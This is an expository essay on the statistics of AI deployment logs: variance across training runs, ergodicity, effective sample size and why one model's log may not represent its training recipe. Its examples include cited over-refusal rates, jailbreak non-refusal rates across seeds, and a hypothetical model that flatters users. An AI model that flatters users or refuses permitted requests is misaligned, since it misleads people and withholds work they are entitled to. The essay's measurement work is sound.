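# Whether one deployed model's logged behaviour represents its wider distribution of behaviour

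## What a log records and what it might stand for

Companies that deploy AI models keep records of conversations, incident counts and agent runs, in which a model attempts a task over many steps and tool calls. A log is the stored record of a deployed model's interactions, or the part of it that analysts are allowed to read. Developers and outside researchers use logs to estimate how often a model refuses requests, deceives users or breaks a rule, and they usually want the estimate to apply beyond the interactions they read.

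A very large log can still be incomplete. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four OpenAI deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, but left out business customers and every conversation with a file attached.

In a smaller, invented example, a log holds 10,000 conversations with one model, each containing a single request from a different user. The model refuses 1,200 of the requests, so the prevalence of refusal (the share of interactions in which it occurs) is 12%. Apart from labelling mistakes, this figure is exact for those 10,000 conversations. It becomes uncertain when someone applies it to a target population, the full set of interactions or models that the estimate should describe.

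### Four target populations

The population closest to the log is everything the same model did in the same period. If the operator drew the 10,000 conversations at random from the month's traffic, the log is an ordinary survey sample, and the textbook error formulas apply.

A log might also stand for the same model under later traffic, when the weights are unchanged but different people send different requests. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within one deployment than they changed when a new model replaced the old one, though OpenAI also updated its system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to a model) during this time, which complicates the comparison. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming described the general problem in the 1940s, when he distinguished studies that lead to action on the material sampled from studies that lead to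 action on the process behind it. In studies of a process, the standard error leaves out the most important uncertainty, which is that conditions change.

A developer about to release a successor model instead wants to know how the new model will behave on the same traffic. Analysts can approximate this by having the new model write the next response to a prefix of a logged conversation, meaning everything up to and including a chosen user message. Without such a replay, the old model's 12% is evidence about the successor only to the extent that the developer trained both alike. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found refusal behaviour fairly stable within model families. The over-refusal rate on one set of prompts was 6.62% for Llama-2-7B and 8.61% for Llama-3.1-8B, two of Meta's open models. That is a rise of only two percentage points but 30% in relative terms, and the paper notes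 that its data cannot establish whether the stability will last into future generations.

The remaining target is the set of other models that the same training could have produced. A training run is one complete training of a model and yields one set of weights. The recipe is the data, architecture and procedure that several runs share. The training seed is a number that fixes a run's controlled randomness, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A developer who repeated the recipe with a new seed would get a different model, which might refuse 9% or 15% of the same requests. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish an artifact, the particular model that someone tested, from the procedure that made it. They trained 25 copies of Google's language model BERT because most published findings about BERT rested on a few released checkpoints, and nobody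 could say which findings were true of the procedure and not only of those checkpoints.

This last target matters to a researcher who claims that a certain dataset makes models refuse more, and to a developer who plans to retrain, but an operator who will keep serving the same weights can ignore it.

The log's 12% refusal rate is a time average, taken along one continuing record, while the recipe's mean refusal rate is an ensemble average, taken across many separate records or models. The two agree when the process is ergodic. One model's record cannot meet that condition with respect to its recipe if training runs differ in their long-run refusal rates.

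### The nested model

A simple model separates the things that push an observed refusal rate up or down. Let $Y$ be 1 when the model refuses a request and 0 when it complies. Then

$$Y = \mu + a_{\text{run}} + b_{\text{user}} + c_{\text{conversation}} + e.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean refusal rate across all training runs of the recipe and all users. The training-run effect $a$ is the difference between this model's rate and that mean. The user effect $b$ is the further shift for a particular user, and the conversation effect $c$ is the further shift for a particular conversation with that user. The last term, $e$, is sampling noise. A language model samples its words at random, so it can refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time.

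Suppose the recipe's mean refusal rate is 10% and this model's is 2 points higher. A user who works on computer security often asks about malware, which adds 20 points, but today's request is a harmless question about passwords, which subtracts 12. The chance of refusal is then 20%. The actual outcome is either 0 or 1, and $e$ is that outcome minus the chance of refusal.

The model is nested because conversations sit inside users, and users sit inside a training run: everyone in the log talked to this one model. Each effect is a deviation from the average one level up, so the effects average to zero and do not correlate with one another under random sampling. Their variances therefore add:

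$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \sigma^2_{\text{run}} + \sigma^2_{\text{user}} + \sigma^2_{\text{conversation}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}.$$

This is an application of the law of total variance. Grouped by training run, the same law reads

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\operatorname{E}[Y \mid \text{run}]\big) + \operatorname{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \text{run})\big].$$

The first term of the sum is the spread of the runs' refusal rates around the recipe's mean, and the second is the variation within a run, averaged over runs. A log from one model supplies only one value of $\operatorname{E}[Y \mid \text{run}]$, so it can't be used to measure that spread. More conversations in the log add information only about the variation within that run.

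Some of the inner terms are also hard to tell apart. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies the law of total variance to benchmark scores and splits the total into data noise, which comes from which questions were drawn, and prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same question differently. Measuring the split directly requires several answers to each question. A log normally holds one answer per request, so we cannot separate the conversation effect from the sampling noise directly. This matters little for estimating a rate, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome depends only on the rate $p$ and equals $p(1-p)$, which is 0.1056 at a rate of 12%.

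User effects add more uncertainty when the same people appear in the log repeatedly. The survey statistician Leslie Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language-model evaluation, is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an average: $1 + \rho(\bar n - 1)$, where $\bar n$ is the number of observations per cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. If 1,000 users had each supplied ten of the 10,000 conversations, with a correlation of 0.1, the factor would be 1.9, and the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give the same precision, would fall to about 5,300. Clustering in real data can have a larger effect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that standard errors on popular benchmarks can grow more than threefold after allowing for related questions.

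This way of thinking comes from educational testing. In 1963, the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser set out generalizability theory, which replaces the single error term of older test theory with a separate variance for each source of error. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, explains it with a writing test in which two raters mark three essays from each person. The error variance is 0.12 when the examiner wants scores that hold for any essay topic and any rater. With the same test and marks, it drops to 0.05 when she treats the three topics as fixed, because she is then claiming only that the scores hold for those topics.

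An analyst who puts an error bar on one model's log is treating the training run as fixed. The error bar is correct for that model, but a reader would be wrong to apply it to the training recipe, because another run of the same recipe could produce a model that behaves differently.

Researchers have begun to use the theory on AI systems, mostly to separate the model's effect on results from the test's. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) estimates how much a model's ranking of outcomes changes with the instrument used to elicit it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) treats five models, four benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software wrapped around a model) as sources of variance, and estimates how consistent a model's standing on safety would be if the scaffold and benchmark changed. The estimate is 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0 to 0.879, which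 is too wide to support a firm conclusion.

### The refusal log worked through

To see how much the training run can matter, assume that refusal rates across runs of the recipe have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With $R$ runs and $n$ independent conversations from each, the error of the average refusal rate as an estimate of the recipe's mean is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R} + \frac{p(1-p)}{Rn}}.$$

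Each variance shrinks only with its own sample size: the spread between runs with the number of runs, and the sampling variance with the total number of conversations. At a refusal rate of 12% this gives, in percentage points:

| Data | Sampling error | Error from the spread between runs | Total error about the recipe's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 10,000 conversations | 0.325 | 3.00 | 3.02 |
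| 1 run, 1,000,000 conversations | 0.032 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 5 runs, 2,000 conversations each | 0.325 | 1.34 | 1.38 |
| 20 runs, 500 conversations each | 0.325 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The 10,000 conversations are enough to estimate the refusal rate of the model that produced the log, with a 95% interval of about 11.4% to 12.6%. The interval for the recipe's refusal rate is about 6% to 18% if run effects follow a bell curve, and a hundred times more conversations from the same model would barely narrow it. Spreading the original 10,000 over five models would cut the error in the recipe's estimate by more than half, but would require considerably more training.

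The five models could also answer the same 2,000 replayed prefixes instead of each answering requests from its own users. Brennan calls this design crossed rather than nested. An unusual batch of requests would affect all five models together, so the error in estimating the recipe's mean could rise, at worst to about 1.5 points. But comparisons between the models would be more precise, because no model could look better by getting easier requests. Wang shows that on a coding benchmark of 164 questions, matching two models' answers question by question reduces the standard error of their difference from 6% to 4%.

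The assumed 3 points are realistic. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical distance of 3.44 points between one small model's rate of non-refusal on jailbreak prompts and the mean for its training recipe. For the average of three models, the typical distance is 1.99 points, smaller by the factor of $\sqrt{3}$ that the formula predicts. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), two fine-tuning seeds gave results as much as 8 points apart on one over-refusal test.

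Physicists have tested something close to the case in the million-conversation row. *Testing machine-learned distributions against Monte Carlo data* (2026) trains a generative model repeatedly on the same simulation data with different seeds and draws a million samples from each trained model. Drawing a million samples takes only about half a second, but the paper finds that variation between the trained models dominates its uncertainty and that drawing more samples leaves the uncertainty effectively unchanged.

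### Why the log cannot supply the missing number

The 3-point spread between runs had to be assumed because it can't be estimated from the log. The same model could have produced the same 10,000 conversations whether the true spread was zero or 10 points, and more logs from that model would not reveal which. Sellam and colleagues make the same point about their 25 BERTs, which make it possible to estimate the variance due to the pre-training seed, whereas a single trained model would not.

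Run noise can be estimated indirectly, but the estimate can be far off. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) switches training ingredients on and off across 16 configurations of a small language model. With only one seed per configuration, the researchers could not measure run noise directly, so they inferred it from the spread of the ingredients' effects, assuming that most ingredients do nothing. They estimated the error of an effect at 0.0102 nats, the unit of the model's loss. Repeated runs later gave 0.0013 nats for effects averaged over two seeds. If run errors are independent, this is equivalent to about 0.0018 nats for one seed, which makes the indirect estimate more than five times too large.

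Even with several runs, some of the visible spread between them is sampling noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) found that standard training runs vary substantially on a finite test set but little on the distribution it was drawn from, and that seeds that score well on one test set do no better than average on another. In the nested model, with 100 conversations per run, sampling alone would scatter the observed refusal rates by 3.2 points, more than the assumed true spread of 3. An analyst has to subtract the sampling variance before attributing the rest to training. With 2,000 conversations per run, sampling accounts for only about a twentieth of the observed variance.

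The larger obstacle is money. *Signal and Noise* (2025) trained ten one-billion-parameter models with different initial weights and ten more with different data orders, but calls such measurements too expensive for large models. As a partial substitute, it finds that benchmarks whose scores vary more between successive checkpoints of one run also tend to vary more between seeds, so a developer can roughly estimate seed noise from saved checkpoints. The finding concerns benchmark scores, and it is an open question whether it also holds for refusal rates in live traffic. It is also of little use to someone who has only the log, which contains the finished model's behaviour but not that of earlier checkpoints.

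## When one long record equals many separate ones

An analyst with one model's log can compute a time average but often wants an ensemble average. Probability theory gives an exact condition under which the first can replace the second. That condition concerns infinitely long records, so a real log must also be long enough, and the length needed depends on how strongly its entries are correlated.

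### Birkhoff's theorem

The theorem applies to stationary processes, whose statistics do not depend on when observation begins. If a model's traffic and behaviour are stationary, a run of ten consecutive requests has the same chance of containing three refusals in June as in March. Let $X_t$ be the $t$-th interaction in a record, and let $f(X_t)$ be 1 when the behaviour of interest occurs and 0 otherwise.

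In 1931 the American mathematician George Birkhoff proved that time averages in such systems settle down to a limit, and the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin carried the result over to random processes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantum-Samplers for Stochastic Processes with Quantum Sequence Models*, rely on the theorem because they have only a single long sequence from which to estimate probabilities. In their notation, with probability 1,

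$$\lim_{L \to \infty} \frac{1}{L} \sum_{t=0}^{L-1} f(X_t) = \operatorname{E}(f \mid \mathcal{C}).$$

The left side is the rate of the behaviour along one endless record. The right side is the expected rate given the invariant set in which the record started, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the collection of all invariant sets. A set of records is invariant if deleting a record's first entry never moves the record into or out of the set. For example, the set of records with a long-run refusal rate above 10% is invariant, because deleting one entry doesn't change a long-run rate. The set of records that open with a refusal is not invariant, because a record's second entry may not be a refusal.

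If every invariant set has probability 0 or 1, the process is ergodic. Knowing where the record started then doesn't help predict its long-run average, and the right side is the plain expectation $\operatorname{E}(f)$, which is the ensemble average. If the process splits into two invariant sets that both have positive probability, each record stays in one of them forever, so its average describes only that set.

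Training splits records in this way because a deployed model keeps the weights from one run. The run effect in the nested model is the error that remains even in an endless log. Its variance is $\operatorname{Var}(\operatorname{E}[f \mid \mathcal{C}])$, which is zero for an ergodic process.

### A behaviour that comes and goes

Suppose a model sometimes flatters the user during a conversation. If it is not flattering the user on one turn, it starts on the next with probability 0.02, and if it is, it stops with probability 0.08. This two-state chain is a simple way to represent carryover, where showing a behaviour on one turn makes it more likely on the next.

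With $X_t$ equal to 1 on a turn with flattery and 0 otherwise, the chance of flattery on the next turn is 0.92 after a flattering turn and 0.02 after any other, so

$$\operatorname{E}[X_{t+1} \mid X_t] = 0.02 + 0.9\,X_t.$$

The long-run rate $p$ satisfies $p = 0.02 + 0.9p$, which gives 20%. Any departure from 20% is multiplied by 0.9 each turn. This factor is the second eigenvalue of the chain's transition matrix (the first is always 1) and also the correlation between one turn and the next. Turns $k$ apart have a correlation of $0.9^k$.

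The chain can move from either state to the other, so it is ergodic, and flattery will make up close to 20% of the turns in a long enough log. But a thousand turns hold much less information than a thousand independent observations. Episodes of flattery last 12.5 turns on average and the gaps between them average 50, so a thousand-turn log contains only about 16 episodes.

The effective sample size follows from the variance of an average. For $n$ observations with the same variance $\sigma^2$,

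$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \text{sum of one observation's correlations with all the others}\right),$$

where the sum is an average over the observations if they differ in this respect. In a long chain, the correlations with later turns are 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, which add up to 9. Those with earlier turns add up to another 9. The variance is therefore 19 times what it would be with independent turns, and 1,000 turns count as about 53. For any chain with this pattern of correlations and an eigenvalue $\lambda$, the factor is $(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$.

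The standard error of the measured rate is about 5.5 percentage points. An analyst who treated the turns as independent would calculate 1.3 points and report an interval less than a quarter as wide as it should be.

Starting conditions also affect the measured rate. If every conversation begins without flattery, the flattery rate is 0 on the first turn and climbs towards 20%, averaging only 11% over 20 turns. Many short conversations would then give a lower estimate than one very long conversation, even with the same transition probabilities, and collecting more short conversations would not remove the difference. The short conversations are not stationary, because the flattery rate depends on how far along the conversation is.

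### A behaviour fixed from the start

Now suppose that one deployment in five flatters on every turn and the others never do. The ensemble rate is again 20%, and a single turn from a randomly chosen deployment has the same distribution as a turn from the chain in its long-run state. But each log shows flattery on either 0% or 100% of turns. The process is stationary, and each log's time average converges at once to the rate for that kind of deployment instead of the ensemble rate.

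Every turn in such a log has a correlation of 1 with every other turn, so the variance factor for $n$ turns is $1 + (n-1) = n$. The effective sample size is therefore 1, however long the log is.

The two cases lie on one scale. The next table shows chains that all have a rate of 20% but switch at different speeds. Each log has 1,000 turns and starts from the chain's long-run distribution.

| Chance of starting / stopping, per turn | Average episode | Effective sample size | Logs that show exactly 0% or 100% |
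|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 / 0.08 | 12.5 turns | 53 | almost none |
| 0.002 / 0.008 | 125 turns | 5.6 | 11% |
| 0.00002 / 0.00008 | 12,500 turns | 1.03 | 97% |
| 0 / 0 | permanent | 1 | 100% |

The chain in the third row is ergodic, but 1,000 turns are too few for that to help much. An analyst who saw no flattery in them would normally assume that turns are independent and report an upper limit of about 0.3% on its rate. She could not tell from the log that this assumption was wrong, because a series of identical values has no variation from which to estimate a correlation.

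Kish's design effect comes from the same variance formula. Each observation has a correlation of $\rho$ with the $m-1$ others in its group and none with the rest, so the factor is $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With $k$ groups, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

which approaches $k/\rho$ as the groups grow. A log from 1,000 users with a within-user correlation of 0.1 can never be worth more than 10,000 independent conversations, however often those users return.

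A training run is also a cluster. In the refusal example, the assumed spread of 3 percentage points between runs is a variance of 0.0009, out of a total variance of 0.1056. Two conversations with the same model therefore have a correlation of about 0.0085 when the target is the recipe. Because all 10,000 conversations share this small correlation, they estimate the recipe's mean refusal rate only about as precisely as one conversation with each of 116 separately trained models would. Increasing the log to a million conversations would raise that equivalent number of models only to 117.

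In the flattery chain, distant turns are almost uncorrelated, so the average correlation between pairs of turns falls as the log grows. Within a training run, the correlation between conversations stays at 0.0085 however far apart they are, so more data from the same model stops helping.

### Wealth in a repeated coin game

Time and ensemble averages can also differ without any permanent split between records. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) repeats an example from the physicist Ole Peters in which a player's wealth is multiplied each round by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so mean wealth across many players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins and loses equally often multiplies her wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$ every two rounds, so she loses about 5% a round ($\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$).

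After 100 rounds, players who started with \$100 have about \$13,150 on average, but the median player has 52 cents, and only about 14% are ahead. The average is high because a few players with long winning streaks hold most of the money.

Birkhoff's theorem does not apply to wealth here, because wealth is not stationary and its distribution keeps spreading as the game goes on. The theorem does apply to the logarithm of the multiplier, which is drawn independently each round. Its average is about −0.053, both along one player's record and across players. The game is therefore ergodic for this logarithm but not for wealth.

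People have long averaged across players. According to *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, Fermat and Pascal gave probabilities a meaning in 1654 by placing an event among parallel universes, although they could have placed it among successive events in time.

A refusal rate cannot compound the way wealth does, because each request counts once regardless of what happened before. The coin game is a closer match for agents that manage something cumulative, such as a trading balance. The average balance over many runs could rise while the typical run lost money.

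### One long chain or several

Statisticians faced a practical version of this problem with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method for sampling from a complicated distribution. A program steps randomly from point to point, under rules that make its long-run frequencies match the distribution, and the user has to decide when it has run long enough. In 1992, Charles Geyer recommended one long run, or chain, in *Statistical Science*, while Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin recommended several chains in the same journal.

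Geyer argued that one long chain is more efficient than several short ones. Each chain starts at an arbitrary point that influences its early steps, so ten chains waste ten times as many steps as one. If a long chain has not covered the whole distribution, ten chains a tenth as long are unlikely to do better.

Gelman and Rubin were more worried about false confidence. A chain that is stuck in one region can look perfectly settled, and the user cannot tell from its output that other regions exist. They recommended starting several chains from widely scattered points and checking whether the chains agree. Their diagnostic, now usually written R-hat, compares the variation between chains with the variation inside them. In its common textbook form, for chains of length $n$,

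$$\hat R = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{n-1}{n}W + S^2}{W}},$$

where $W$ is the average variance within a chain and $S^2$ is the variance of the chains' averages. If all the chains explore the same distribution, $S^2$ becomes small as they lengthen and R-hat approaches 1. Users have often treated values below 1.1 as acceptable.

For several 1,000-turn logs from the first flattery chain, R-hat would typically be about 1.01. R-hat divides by $W$, which is zero when every log is constant, so a behaviour fixed from the start needs a less extreme example. If four in five deployments flatter on 5% of turns and the rest on 80%, the ensemble rate is still 20%. Five long logs, one of them from the 80% group, would then give an R-hat of about 1.6.

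$S^2$ cannot be calculated from a single log. Some users split one chain in half and compare the halves, which can reveal a rate that drifts over time. But if a deployment flatters on 5% of turns, both halves of its log would show about 5%, whether or not other deployments have the same rate.

Several logs can also fail if they all come from the same kind of deployment. Five randomly chosen deployments would all be of the 5% kind about a third of the time, and R-hat would then be close to 1. It takes 14 deployments to bring that risk below 5%, but 14 short logs still protect better than one log of any length.

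Geyer's advice to run one long chain works best when the user knows that the chain can reach every part of the distribution. The designer of a simulation can often prove this, but nobody can prove it across training runs, because each run produces its own weights and one model's log comes from only one set. Gelman and Rubin's advice to run several chains from different starting points is therefore more suitable for studying a training recipe. One long log is still efficient for studying a single model, provided its behaviour does not get stuck for long periods.

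### The same problem with human subjects

Psychologists usually have the opposite kind of data, with many people measured once or a few times, and want to draw conclusions about individuals. This requires a person's variances and correlations over time, as well as their mean, to match the population's at any moment, according to Matilda's *Ergodicity*, a page on a Utrecht University methods website.

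In *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) tested this on six existing datasets with repeated measurements. In one, 78 people rated their moods and behaviour by phone four times a day for 30 days. The researchers analysed each person's answers over time as one record. They then analysed everyone's first answers as one group sample, everyone's second answers as another, and so on, and compared the two sets of results.

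The averages agreed to some degree, but one person's answers over time had two to four times the variance of a group's answers at a single moment. Relationships between variables could also change. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* highlights the study's results on fear and avoidance, where the correlation was always positive across people but varied widely within individuals and was negative for a few.

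Fisher and colleagues illustrate the danger with typing. Experienced typists are faster and make fewer mistakes, so speed and mistakes are negatively correlated across people. But each typist makes more mistakes when she speeds up. Logs could mislead in a similar way. People who hold long conversations might be experienced users who are seldom refused, while each user's chance of a refusal rises as the conversation goes on. An analyst who compared users would then wrongly conclude that refusals become less likely as a conversation goes on.

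In 2019, Adolf and Fried objected to the paper's claim that group findings apply to individuals only when a process is ergodic. In *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, they point out that when people differ in known ways, inferences can still work after an analyst accounts for those differences. They call this conditional equivalence. Randomization can achieve it by design because it balances unknown differences between people, so a trial can estimate the effect on the average person if that effect is stable over time.

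The objection also applies to logs, because records from different training runs can be non-ergodic as a group even when each run is ergodic on its own. An analyst who knows which run produced each log can estimate each run's rate separately and average the results. A developer can also assign users at random to two models and compare the models fairly without knowing how the users differ. Neither method reveals anything about training runs missing from the data.

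### Are language models ergodic?

Marín (2025) makes a much broader claim in *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models*. He argues that language models are non-ergodic because the probability of each new token (a word or piece of a word) depends on all the earlier ones. In a story, for example, the characters and setting chosen at the start limit everything that can happen later. He treats this asymmetry in time as a mark of non-ergodic systems, and sees further evidence in a finding that models learn only some of the statistical tendencies of language.

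These observations do not establish the claim. The flattery chain also depends on its past, but it is ergodic because that influence fades. Ergodicity fails only when some difference between records becomes permanent. An ergodic process can also be asymmetric in time. One that usually moves from A to B to C and back to A has a clear direction but still visits all three states in stable proportions. A model that never produces certain sentences can still be ergodic over the ones it does produce.

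A simple theoretical argument supports the opposite conclusion for a hypothetical model that generates text endlessly and conditions only on its last $K$ tokens. Standard sampling gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, so any sequence of $K$ tokens can follow any other within $K$ steps. The context window's contents therefore form a finite Markov chain that is ergodic because every state can reach every other.

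This proof has little practical value. The number of possible windows is enormous, and a model, like the slow chain in the table, might take far longer than any real log covers to move from one kind of text to another. Many operators also use sampling methods that set the smallest probabilities to zero, and the proof doesn't hold for those methods.

*Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives a more concrete answer for one small process. The researchers gave a model a word whose letters add up to 100, counting A as 1 and Z as 26, and asked for another such word. The model might go from WIZARDS to BUZZY, for example. Each call showed the model only the current word. With OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, about 20,000 calls produced 645 different words.

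The researchers then drew the network of observed moves. Of the 645 words, 630, including all four starting words, formed one connected class, in which a chain of observed moves led from any word to any other. The other 15 had each appeared once, and no call had started from them, so where they would have led is unknown. Song and colleagues conclude that the process has a single long-run distribution that does not depend on the starting word.

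That result refutes the claim that anything a language model does repeatedly must be non-ergodic. It is weaker evidence about conversations, because the experiment removed the history that Marín's argument depends on. A connected network also shows only that the model can get from one word to another, and it might do so very slowly.

Two other models behaved quite differently on the same task. In 20,000 calls each, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 5 valid words and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13. Each model also ran 100 ten-step chains, starting from common words, rare words and nonsense strings. The word ATTITUDE appeared in 89 of Claude's chains, after 2.3 steps on average, and in 99 of Gemini's, usually after one step.

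A process that ends up in the same place from every starting word has the same long-run average for all of them, so low variety of this kind is not a sign of non-ergodicity. Nearly all of Gemini's valid answers were either ATTITUDE (54%) or DISCIPLINE (46%), and one long record would measure those shares well.

Whether the process is ergodic depends on whether it includes the choice of model. Suppose someone picks one of the three models at random and keeps using it. ATTITUDE made up 69% of Claude's valid answers and 54% of Gemini's, while GPT-5 nano spread its answers over hundreds of words. A record from any one model, however long, would not give ATTITUDE's average share across all three, so the three together form a non-ergodic process.

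Landgrebe and Smith define non-ergodicity with respect to an observable, meaning a particular measured quantity. But when they turn to machine learning, they equate it with a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. These are separate problems. The deployments with fixed flattery rates are non-ergodic as a group, even though none of them changes over time. Conversely, a developer could train a model on requests from one country and deploy it in another where the traffic is ergodic. A longer log from the second country would then correct the estimate, but a longer log would not help with the fixed deployments.

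Even for the same process, whether one log is representative depends on what is measured. If two kinds of deployment write equally long messages but flatter at different rates, a log from one deployment gives the right average message length for all of them but the wrong overall flattery rate.

Süzen (2025), in *Ergodicity detection algorithms*, describes ergodicity as a regime that a system reaches over a given interval, once the gap between the time average and the ensemble average is small enough for the purpose. The system does not have to visit every possible state first. In his simulations with random sequences of symbols, the gap shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of draws, with fitted exponents between −0.49 and −0.51.

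We would expect that rate from independent draws. With correlated records, the error eventually falls at the same square-root rate, but it is larger for the same number of turns. Measuring a 20% rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes 1,600 independent turns, about 30,400 turns from the first flattery chain, or about 32 million from the chain that switches a thousand times more slowly. If each deployment's behaviour never changes, no number of turns from a single deployment is enough.

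## How training runs from the same recipe come to differ

Two training runs of the same recipe rarely produce the same model. They differ partly because of deliberate randomness, which a developer can repeat by reusing the training seed, and partly because of randomness from the hardware.

### What the seed controls

A training run starts from random weights. It then processes small batches of examples in a random order, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Many recipes add dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step, and image models often train on randomly shifted or flipped copies of the pictures. All these random choices come from a stream of pseudo-random numbers determined by the seed.

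Two training runs with the same seed can drift apart because the seed does not determine the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Graphics processors split long sums into parts that may finish in a different order each time. Computers round the result of every addition, so a different order can change the last digit. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ gives 0.6. Engineers can force a fixed order. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Butterfly Effect* and confirmed that two networks with the same seed were then identical.

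Changing a single weight in its last digit is enough to make training runs differ. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) describes training a network twice under identical settings, except that one weight in the first layer was changed by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. The final loss changed by about 18 million times as much as the weight had. Any randomness that alters the weights at all causes at least this much variation, which is why a rounding difference and a new data order have similar effects.

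### How a small difference grows

Let $\theta_t$ be the weights after $t$ steps, $\ell$ the loss and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. Plain gradient descent moves the weights by

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla \ell(\theta_t).$$

Suppose a second copy of the network differs by a tiny amount $\delta_t$ and receives the same batch. Subtracting one update from the other gives

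$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_t,$$

where $H_t$ is the matrix of the loss's curvatures. Along a direction with curvature $h$, each step multiplies the difference by $1 - \eta h$. If the loss curves gently upwards, like the inside of a bowl, the two copies move closer together. If it curves downwards, like a ridge, $h$ is negative and they roll apart. They also separate if the bowl is so steep that $\eta h$ exceeds 2, because each step then overshoots the bottom by more than the last.

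With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of −0.5, for example, the difference grows by 5% a step, or about 17,000-fold in 200 steps. The approximation holds only while the difference is small and the curvature is steady. Kwok and colleagues looked for this exponential growth over whole training runs and did not find it, so the equation explains how a difference can start to grow but not the rate they measured.

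### Loss barriers

Two networks can have very different weights and still do nearly the same thing, so distance between weights is a poor guide to whether training has produced a different model. A common alternative is to walk in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and see how much worse the networks in between perform. The loss barrier is the largest rise along the way:

$$B = \sup_{0<\alpha<1}\big[\ell(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta') - \alpha\,\ell(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')\big].$$

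If both networks have a loss of 0.13 and the highest loss between them is 1.5, the barrier is 1.37. A barrier near zero suggests that both networks lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss, and that averaging their weights would give a working model.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Jonathan Frankle and colleagues tested whether training was stable to SGD noise. They copied a partly trained network and finished training each copy with different SGD noise. If the barrier between the resulting networks was about zero, they called those networks linearly mode connected and the network they had copied stable. Networks became stable early in training. The noise continued from the moment of copying to the end of training, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of a disturbance at one particular step.

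### The butterfly effect in training

To isolate the effect of a single disturbance, Kwok and colleagues trained a network to a chosen step, copied it, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and finished training both with identical batches and arithmetic. Most of their experiments trained ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, usually for 20,000 to 25,000 steps.

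They disturbed the weights either with an extra gradient step from another batch or with random noise in all directions. The disturbances ranged from 0.01% to 10% of the scale of the network's initial weights. To make even smaller disturbances, they changed only a fraction of the weights, down to a single weight.

At the start of training, changing a single weight produced a barrier, even though this disturbs the network less than hardware rounding does. The same disturbances had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through. After half of training, only disturbances of about 10% of the initial scale produced any barrier. Extra gradient steps had a larger effect than random noise, but at initialization both produced high barriers, so the early sensitivity comes mainly from the state of the network rather than the direction of the disturbance.

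The researchers also measured the straight-line distance between the two sets of final weights. It was nearly the same whatever the size of the original disturbance, so the starting size of a difference hardly matters once the runs have begun to diverge.

Two networks can behave identically and still have a barrier between them. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, does not change what a network computes, but two reordered copies of the same network could have a high barrier between them. Kwok and colleagues therefore used an algorithm to match up the neurons and measured the barrier again, but it was no lower. The algorithm may have missed a better matching, but the result suggests that the networks had learned different functions.

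Their fourth measure, angular CKA, compares the networks' internal responses to the same images, on a scale from 0 for identical representations to $\pi/2$ for unrelated ones. Earlier and larger disturbances produced larger angles. Combining the predictions of two ResNets also improved accuracy more when the angle between them was larger, as one would expect if they made different mistakes. Yet the trained networks all scored between 88% and 90% on the test images, so one could not have detected the split from test accuracy alone.

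A longer warm-up (the phase in which the learning rate rises from near zero) and a wider, shallower network each reduced the sensitivity, but combining them did not eliminate it at initialization. The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on whether larger batches and weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, reduce or increase it.

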